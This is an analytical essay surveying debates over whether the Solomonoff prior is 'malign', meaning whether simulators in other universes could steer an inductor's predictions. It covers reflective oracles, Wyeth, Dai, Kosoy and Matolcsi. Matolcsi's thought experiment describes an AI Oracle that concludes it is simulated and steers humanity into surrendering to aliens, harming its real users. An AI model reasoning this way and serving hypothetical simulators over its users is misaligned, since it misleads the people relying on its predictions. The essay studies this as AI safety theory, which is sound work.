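Nobody has shown which game the simulators' problem resembles. Choosing a stream to copy seems closer to the first game, since the camera's record usually doesn't depend on anyone's guesses about the prior, while deceiving an inductor that may account for deception seems closer to matching pennies.

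### Reflective oracles

The commenter also pointed to a mathematical model in which self-reference causes no contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with two computer programs that play matching pennies and have each other's code. If each tried to predict the other by running it, neither would ever finish. To solve this, the paper gives both programs a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs a 1 greater than $p$?", even when the machine consults the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. A machine can home in on the probability by trying one value of $p$ after another, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes as a binary search.

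The hardest case is a "liar" machine, which queries the oracle on whether it is more likely than not to output a 1, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. Let $y$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the liar outputs a 1 with probability $1-y$. If $y$ were below 1/2, the liar would output a 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making $y$ equal to 1. If $y$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making $y$ equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so $y$ is exactly 1/2, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this holds for every reflective oracle.

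Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist. They also showed that agents who use one to maximise their expected utility play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Reflective oracles also remove a difficulty that nostalgebraist noticed. If people inside programs could consult the exact universal prior, the prior over those more powerful programs would no longer be the universal prior. In Kusum's more technical description, a stronger device can compute the original prior's predictions, but it cannot compute an optimal predictor for programs that use the device itself. With a reflective oracle, the optimal predictor is one of the hypotheses it considers, and other hypotheses can use its forecasts. A civilisation can therefore consistently consult the prior that contains it.

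This doesn't show that beings with ordinary computers can do the same. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a version of AIXI built on such an oracle therefore has an "anytime" algorithm, which keeps revising its answer and can be stopped at any moment. But here too, limit computability gives no estimate of the error.

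The oracle also gives simulators only the inductor's forecasts, not the data they need. A program that repeats these forecasts until a chosen moment and then deviates never predicts better than the inductor, so its share of the weight stays at its starting value, which is about $2^{-100}$ if the program takes 100 bits to describe. To gain weight, simulators have to predict the camera better than the inductor does, and that still requires a copy of the camera's record.

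### Whether a message gets through

A sceptic in the thread argued that reflective oracles achieve consistency by making their answers useless. If a universe's inhabitants can see its future in the prior, they can decide to do the opposite, as in the grandfather paradox. The oracle avoids the contradiction by partly randomizing the future it shows. Similarly, the only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for everyone to choose at random. The sceptic suspected that any message simulators tried to send through the prior would therefore be essentially random bits.

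The commenter who had brought up reflective oracles replied that a fact could pass from level to level unchanged as long as nothing paradoxical determined it. The sceptic answered that if simulators need the oracle to compose their message, the message depends on the oracle's answers. Doing the opposite of what the oracle predicts produces noise, while doing what it predicts allows several consistent futures, and the theory doesn't determine which one the oracle will choose. For example, a machine that outputs whichever bit the oracle predicts is more likely could always output a 1, always output a 0, or output each half the time.

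But knowing that the future is one of several can still be informative. The commenter gave an example with $2^{100}$ possible actions, only two of which are consistent. Anyone who knows which two has 99 bits of information compared with a random guess. The sceptic then suggested that an oracle can narrow down only those actions that don't depend on its answers. The commenter replied that this can't be true in general, because equilibria often narrow down what players do even though each player's choice depends on the others'. The two firms are an example, since each responds to the other but only one pair of quantities is consistent. The sceptic accepted this point but still wanted a formal model of the simulators' situation, which nobody in the thread produced, and expected it to need unrealistically strong assumptions.

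Simulators have no reason to broadcast if the sceptic's suspicion is correct, because random bits don't serve their goals. But if the commenter is correct, simulators can influence an inductor even though they can't fully predict the effects.

### Which approximation

In a comment that appears to be his, Christiano called nostalgebraist's criticism "basically correct", but said that the hypothetical is confused, not that the argument is wrong. According to the comment, whether an uncomputable prior is malign depends on how the inductor has access to it, or on the kind of approximation if the inductor has only that. It also depends on how much others care about influencing the decisions people make in that situation. This is a substantial concession, since it means we can't call the prior malign without describing the inductor, but simulators could still succeed against some inductors.

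Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* shows how much the choice of approximation can matter, using an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, Putnam constructed a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the prior's prediction, like the environment in Wentworth's clearest example. The prior gives the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, so it gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero. Because the prior is computable, a program can print this sequence. Every computable prior therefore rules out some pattern that the universal prior could learn.

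Two computable priors may rule out different patterns. Neth applies a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two priors moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. Defenders of Solomonoff induction say that the choice of universal machine stops mattering with enough data, and that computable approximations make up for the prior being uncomputable. Neth argues that they can't rely on both replies at once. They could accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible, but these would all rule out some of the same computable patterns, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

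Simulators therefore need to know which approximation an inductor uses as well as which universal machine, and the differences between approximations may not disappear with more data. They can concentrate on inductors whose approximations favour them, as they do with universal machines. But if nostalgebraist is right about practical methods, few inductors will use approximations that favour a slow universe. An approximation can still keep useful guarantees, such as the error bound for cut-off induction.

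Participants disagreed about whether the argument applies to predictors that people could build. One thought it was irrelevant to real AI systems because it requires an agent that blindly trusts a module for working out which universe it is in. In this participant's view, a system that grew out of a trained language model could reject universes run by manipulators, as people can. Another expected the problem to arise in most realistic designs, because an AI system can't emulate an environment more complex than itself and would have to reason abstractly about it.

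The commenter who defended idealised models thought the argument described an extreme case of a common fault, a badly specified prior. For instance, a game-playing program uses a learned estimate of how good each position is. If training makes this estimate give too much weight to money, the program's search will consider only plans that bring in a lot of money. The program will act as though money were its ultimate goal, even if its designers specified the right goal exactly.

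## The dispute over whether believing in simulators would be a mistake

Suppose simulators do hold most of the weight. The inductor then expects to see whatever they choose to show it, and its users act on that expectation. The simulators have deceived it only if the expectation is wrong. If the inductor really is more likely to be inside a simulation than outside one, its conclusion is sound, and giving the simulators what they want may be sensible. Wyeth, who studies universal induction at the University of Waterloo, held a view like this in January 2025 but had given up part of it by April.

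### Beliefs held for a reason

Wyeth's *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025) defends Hutter's theoretical agent against criticisms that include Christiano's argument. It argues that the universal prior takes account of another universe only if that universe helps to predict the next observation, and that a universe helps only if it is producing the observations. So an inductor that worries about simulators must think that it may be inside their simulation. Simulators who aren't producing its observations have no way to influence its beliefs. In a footnote, Wyeth wrote that "Bayesians always believe stuff for a reason", and that whatever such a reasoner considers possible might really affect its interests.

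Wyeth saw little reason for an inductor to believe in simulators, since they make the program longer and seem to explain nothing that ordinary physics doesn't. The inductor would also have to guess when the simulators would intervene and in which direction. It would make these guesses with an approximation to the prior, and Wyeth agreed with nostalgebraist that this makes distant civilisations hard to predict. Each day without an intervention also makes one look less likely. Wyeth compared this to Laplace's rule, which gives an event that has failed to happen $n$ times in a row a probability of $1/(n+2)$ the next time. After 10,000 days without an intervention, that is about one in 10,000.

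Wyeth also complained that nobody had proved anything, and begged people who argue about program lengths to prove theorems. The complaint was fair, though Wyeth's own objections also lacked proofs.

### A surprise the inductor should not feel

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* credits Wyeth's change of mind to conversations at a conference, above all with Sam Eisenstat. The argument that persuaded Wyeth was that Solomonoff induction does not assume it is running on a computer. Under the prior, its data could come from the inside of a star or from a random cloud of dust. The prior does not include our knowledge that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it.

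This gives the simulator hypothesis something to explain after all. Suppose that only one place in a billion in our universe feeds data to a decision maker. An inductor that treated its data as equally likely to come from any place would assign a one-in-a-billion probability to being in such a place, and would count finding itself there as 30 bits of evidence for any hypothesis that made it certain. The hypothesis that simulators target only decision makers does make it certain. Someone who knew from the start that inductors run only on decision makers' computers would already expect this, and so would not count it as evidence for simulators. These 30 bits are part of the anthropic update, and on Wyeth's new view the inductor is mistaken to count them.

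More data about computers and the people who build them will not correct the mistake, because both hypotheses predict those data equally well.

Wyeth also argued that the simulators can't gain much in this way. They have an advantage if describing a decision maker takes more bits than describing the physics of their universe. But intelligent life pervades their universe, so a program that contains its physics should need few extra bits to define intelligence. The direct hypothesis could use that same program to find the inductor, so the simulators' advantage can't exceed those few extra bits.

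This resembles the idea behind the direct-sampling hypothesis and has the same weakness. Nobody has shown that a program containing one civilisation needs only a few more bits to recognise another.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wyeth calls the inductor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Wei Dai's comment about a trillion simulated planets, left under the January post, uses these names to answer the claim that simulators only make a hypothesis longer. For simplicity, Dai assumed that the two universes have the same laws and no chance events, and differ only in their starting conditions. Each simulation is a full-scale physical reconstruction of the planet, with nanobots as the hidden machinery.

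Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, and let $K(x \mid y)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input. Let $P$ be the laws that Predictoria and Adversaria share, and let $I_P$ and $I_A$ be their respective starting conditions.

| Part of the program | Real planet | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | $K(P)$ | $K(P)$ |
| Starting conditions | $K(I_P \mid P)$ | $K(I_A \mid P)$ |
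| Pointer to the source of the data | To the planet in Predictoria | To one reconstruction in Adversaria |

The first row is identical in both columns. In the second row, Adversaria's starting conditions need not be complicated, because its inhabitants, their reconstructions and their nanobots all arise from running the laws forward. In the third row, both pointers pick out a physical planet. Dai concluded that each reconstruction has about the same weight as the real planet, so a trillion of them together far outweigh it.

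Dai noted that civilisations like Adversaria's must also have a combined weight not much lower than that of civilisations like Predictoria's. This means a civilisation at Predictoria's stage must be fairly likely to go on to build such simulations. Dai thought the number of simulations would more than make up for the civilisations that never built any.

That number may matter less than Dai supposed. In a later comment, Wyeth denied that running a trillion simulations gives simulators a trillion times the weight of running one. If the pointer picks a planet at random, each reconstruction is as easy to find as the real planet, and a trillion of them gain about 40 bits over one. But if the shortest pointer leads to one conspicuous reconstruction, the others add almost nothing. The weights of all the places in a universe can't add up to more than 1, so extra copies can't gain more bits than it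 takes to point to a single copy.

One commenter on the April post suggested that Adversaria might be Predictoria's own future. A later civilisation there could reuse records of the inductor's past inputs. If those records survive, this would remove the first two rows from the comparison, and the simulators would not have to reproduce an exact history.

### How often they could intervene

A complete hypothesis about simulators must also specify when they intervene. Wyeth argued that these moments must have short descriptions, since longer ones would make the hypothesis too long, and that only a limited number of moments can have them. There are about two million programs of 20 bits or fewer, so at most about two in a million of the first trillion moments of a stream have a description that short. Interventions must therefore become rare, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it is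 not in the kind of simulation that gets altered.

Wyeth called this reasoning "pretty cut and dry" but didn't think it answered Christiano. The shortest description of a moment grows very slowly over time, so fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for many years, especially around important decisions.

Dai had given a reason to expect the influence to last. Simulators can stop a simulation some time after intervening in it and use the computer for a new one that starts from the unaltered present. If they altered a tenth of their simulations at each important moment and never restarted any, only 35% would still match Predictoria's record after ten such moments, and about 0.003% after a hundred. With restarts, the number that match would not have to fall.

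Restarts can't sustain the simulators' influence forever, though. A first departure can happen at only one moment, so its prior probabilities across all moments add up to at most 1, however the simulators use their computers. If they start with a lead of 40 bits and nothing unusual ever happens, they can make the inductor assign a 50% probability to an intervention about 40 times, or a 1% probability about 2,760 times, before the direct hypothesis catches up. Wyeth is therefore right about the long run, though Dai is right that it may take a long time to arrive.

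### What both universes would need

Wyeth lists several obstacles for Adversaria:

- Its program must be short.
- It must evolve intelligent life. If the program's text defined intelligence directly, using that definition to find the inductor would be simpler than simulating Adversaria.
- Life must probably evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be too long. Abram Demski noticed this problem. (Christiano's point that some very late times have short descriptions helps only if simulators can use those times.)
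- The inhabitants must care very much about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need a great deal of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with other simulators.

Predictoria must at least be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria, which they can presumably do only approximately.

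Even if all of this holds, Wyeth expected Adversaria to have no drastic lead at the start and to lose weight over time. These obstacles overlap, so we can't simply multiply their probabilities, and Christiano had answers to several of them. Wyeth guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" and was unsure whether the question had any practical importance. Still, Wyeth no longer thought the argument contained an obvious logical flaw.

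Wyeth compares Christiano's argument to one that might persuade someone who believes the mind is separate from the physical world. Such a person might reason that they were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in them. They might conclude that they should find out what He wants, or He may overturn the natural order to punish them. Wyeth had expected Solomonoff induction to reject this argument, but now thinks it would give the argument more weight than we might, because it would assign a low probability to running inside a robot.

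A later note in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* describes the malign prior as a needlessly complicated example of a familiar problem, in which a bad prior stops an agent from exploring. Leike and Hutter had shown that, with some choices of universal machine, AIXI keeps taking the same action because every alternative looks too risky, so it never gets the data that would correct it. An inductor that obeys simulators for fear of punishment is in the same position. Wyeth proposes giving AIXI a record of what happens when somebody acts differently, but this would help with simulators only if the record covered the occasions on which they threaten to act.

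### Kosoy and the Holy One

Wyeth now thinks the problem is that Solomonoff induction lacks information about its own place in the world. Kosoy had already given a broader diagnosis in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The review objects to Xu's suggestion that the trouble comes from a very strange prior, and illustrates the problem with a story.

In one thought experiment, you wake in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards have summoned you, and they call you the Holy One and beg you to mend a weakness in the fabric of their cosmos before monsters come through it. You want to help whoever summoned you, and you are intelligent enough that you soon see how. But you wonder why you are the Holy One, rather than a wizard, a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. You turn to metacosmology, the study of civilisations in simple universes, and find that many of them would simulate a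 world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. The simulation hypothesis explains very well why you are the Holy One, though it explains the laws of this world no better than ordinary physics does. You conclude that the simulators are your true summoners, and start serving them.

The Holy One has neither a universal prior nor an unlimited computer. Kosoy thinks that three conditions are enough for such an attack: the reasoner prefers simple explanations; it is Cartesian, meaning that its hypotheses are about its own observations and actions, so each needs a bridge rule; and it is clever enough to work out some metacosmology. Every powerful reasoner needs to prefer simple explanations, and one that can't work out metacosmology may learn to, so a robust defence probably has to make the reasoner non-Cartesian. On this account, speed priors and neural networks may be vulnerable too.

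The dispute is about more than physics. The milkmaid lives in the same world as the Holy One and could learn the same facts about it, but she should give the simulation hypothesis much less weight because simulators have little reason to target her. Kosoy suspects that reasoners who live in the same universe and don't use bridge rules would come to agree, but has not proved it.

One commenter doubted that a reasoner would act on such a conclusion. The commenter said that no metacosmological argument could persuade them to stab a family member, because a person in front of you motivates you more strongly than an abstract theory does. Kosoy replied that people do accept counterintuitive treatment for their own good, such as surgery, and that some have done strange things because they believed in heaven and hell. The commenter answered that it was hard to imagine being more than 95% confident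 in any such argument, since one could always doubt whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about.

The commenter also asked why a machine would come to believe the simulators' story if Kosoy, an intelligent general reasoner, would not. Kosoy answered that nobody knows metacosmology yet. If it turned out to explain the exact values of physical constants, because simulators liked to simulate those values, and no other explanation existed, then believing in simulators would seem reasonable. This is a strong answer, but it narrows Kosoy's complaint. The milkmaid would have access to that kind of evidence too, so the mistake lies in relying on evidence that depends on who is looking, rather than in the belief itself.

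A Cartesian reasoner might also learn to do without bridge rules by finding a hypothesis that is itself a non-Cartesian reasoner. Kosoy thinks humans may do physics this way. But the inner reasoner could have its own goals, so the Cartesian reasoner might stop trusting the simulators and instead trust another agent with the wrong aims.

The length of bridge rules also matters in arguments unrelated to simulators. In *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025), Demski examines an argument about consciousness that splits a model of the world into physics, a bridge from physics to experience, and a pointer to one observer. A bridge based on patterns in an electromagnetic field may be shorter than one based on computations, which have to be identified through many layers of machinery. If we should adopt the conclusions of Solomonoff induction, this difference favours the theory that consciousness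 is a physical field. Demski doubts that we should, partly because of malign priors, but finds it hard to abandon the preference for simplicity. The example supports Kosoy's point that the length of a bridge rule can decide a question that the observations leave open.

### Matolcsi's Oracle

In November 2024 David Matolcsi went further than Kosoy in doing without Solomonoff's formula. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* imagines a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity must decide whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its territorial demands, and asks the Oracle which choice humanity's President is more likely to approve of ten years later.

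By normal calculations, humanity would win the war and the President would be pleased. But simulating a lone Oracle at a decisive moment takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. The Oracle concludes that it is probably simulated, probably to influence real Oracles that reason in the same way. It estimates what simulators tend to want and finds that the aliens' values are more common across universes than humanity's. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a dissatisfied President if it recommends war. It predicts that giving in will turn out better, so humanity gives in.

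A farmer whose planet passes to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate a farmer in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed. Like the milkmaid and the Holy One, the farmer and the Oracle have different evidence about whether they are simulated. Humanity has relied on evidence that only the Oracle has.

Matolcsi thinks humanity's second mistake matters more: it asked for a probability when it needed an expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for each real one, but the real decision affects a billion times as much as each simulated one. The Oracle is almost certainly simulated, yet the real decision accounts for a thousand times as much of what is at stake as all the simulated ones combined. People who care about consequences should choose as if the decision were real, while agreeing that it probably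 isn't. Christiano had similarly told Kosoy that malign hypotheses may dominate predictions of one's own experiences without dominating the things one considers morally valuable. He warned that the problem returns if an agent has to learn what is valuable from its experiences, for example by using induction to model a human.

One commenter thought that the Oracle made an elementary error in concluding that it was simulated. Matolcsi disagreed, arguing that most beings like the Oracle are in simulations and that it honestly reports what it expects to see. Another commenter called the Oracle defective because its users wanted predictions about the real world and it was good only at predicting simulated ones. Matolcsi and the second commenter can both be right, since the Oracle can be correct about what it will probably see and still seriously harm users who rely on its predictions in the real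 world.

A third commenter raised the familiar objection that the simulators' possible wishes cancel out. Matolcsi answered that nearly all simulators would favour the same action, handing power to an AI that works out what simulators want and serves them. The commenter also argued that an agent open to such reasoning would give its money to anyone who threatened it with a large enough imaginary punishment, and that training would not produce such an agent. Matolcsi agreed that training would not produce such an Oracle, and thought the subject probably had no practical importance in the near future.

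To connect the story to the universal prior, Matolcsi replaces a large number of simulations with a short description. We can't count Oracles in an infinite universe, so we have to weight them, and the universal prior does this by how briefly a program can describe their universe and their place in it. Matolcsi finds it bizarre that the description of their place should matter. A friend who accepted this said that making the hottest object in the known universe must have benefited our souls, because it made us easier to point to.

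Matolcsi regards questions about output rules and uncomputable priors as distractions, since the simulators could live in a universe like ours and just run more simulations. This avoids several of the obstacles on Wyeth's list, but a large number of copies doesn't guarantee a large share of the universal prior, as Wyeth's reply about the trillion simulations shows. Matolcsi's simpler argument may show that an Oracle that counts copies can be manipulated, but it can't by itself show that the universal prior is malign.

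### Refusing to be moved

Some people thought that the inductor's users could keep its beliefs and still deny the simulators any influence. A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested that malign priors are a problem for decision theory more than for induction. Simulators copy an agent's observations only if they expect to influence it, so they have no reason to copy an agent that would never give in. An agent that knows it would never give in can conclude that it probably isn't in their simulation.

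Another participant replied that an agent has to understand its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that this understanding comes from its prior. Under a malign hypothesis, the agent's model of the world begins to predict that most of its available actions will end in disaster. This doesn't look like an attack to the agent, which has no separate beliefs with which to overrule the model.

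The first commenter tried to formalize the idea by defining simulators as malign towards an agent if, given its observations, their simulation is more probable than the real world. The simulation's probability depends on how the agent would respond, and it falls to zero if the agent ignores the simulators. The other participant couldn't see what ignoring them would mean for an agent that has to trust its own model, and the two didn't resolve this. The suggestion seems sound for an agent that can reason about its own policy while forming its beliefs, but Solomonoff induction can't do this because its hypotheses don't describe the inductor.

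### Whether there is a right prior

In the same thread, another commenter proposed a test for whether simulators are cheating. If the universal prior correctly measures how much each universe matters, simulators with most of the weight are offering a fair trade, and an inductor that accepts loses nothing. If the prior exaggerates the importance of universes that are a few bits simpler, the simulators are running a scam. A ten-bit error would make their universe look about a thousand times as important as it is, and the inductor might give up its whole universe for a small share of theirs. The commenter added that any other prior with errors of this size would be open to the same scam.

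The test requires some correct weighting of universes, and people disagree about whether one exists. A commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that switching to expected values doesn't avoid the question, because calculating them also requires a prior over worlds. The commenter thought that choosing such a prior is partly like choosing one's ethics, though mathematical facts make some choices more natural than others. Matolcsi found it plausible that there is an objective measure of how real each part of reality is, but would not base decisions on probabilities alone, because simulators can change them just by making copies. Expected values are harder for them to change, because a tiny simulation has little at stake, and a simulation large enough to matter gives the agent a good reason to take it into account.

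Demski returned to the choice of prior in *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), an essay about what makes reasoning trustworthy. Demski writes that Solomonoff induction captures something important about good reasoning but leaves the universal machine unspecified, and that malign prior arguments show how much the choice of machine can matter. Demski suspects that no short theory will settle which reasoning to trust, and proposes that people and AI systems improve their standards together over time. A commenter suggested separating the parts of a reasoner, so that one part could investigate what manipulators might want while the others treated its conclusions with care.
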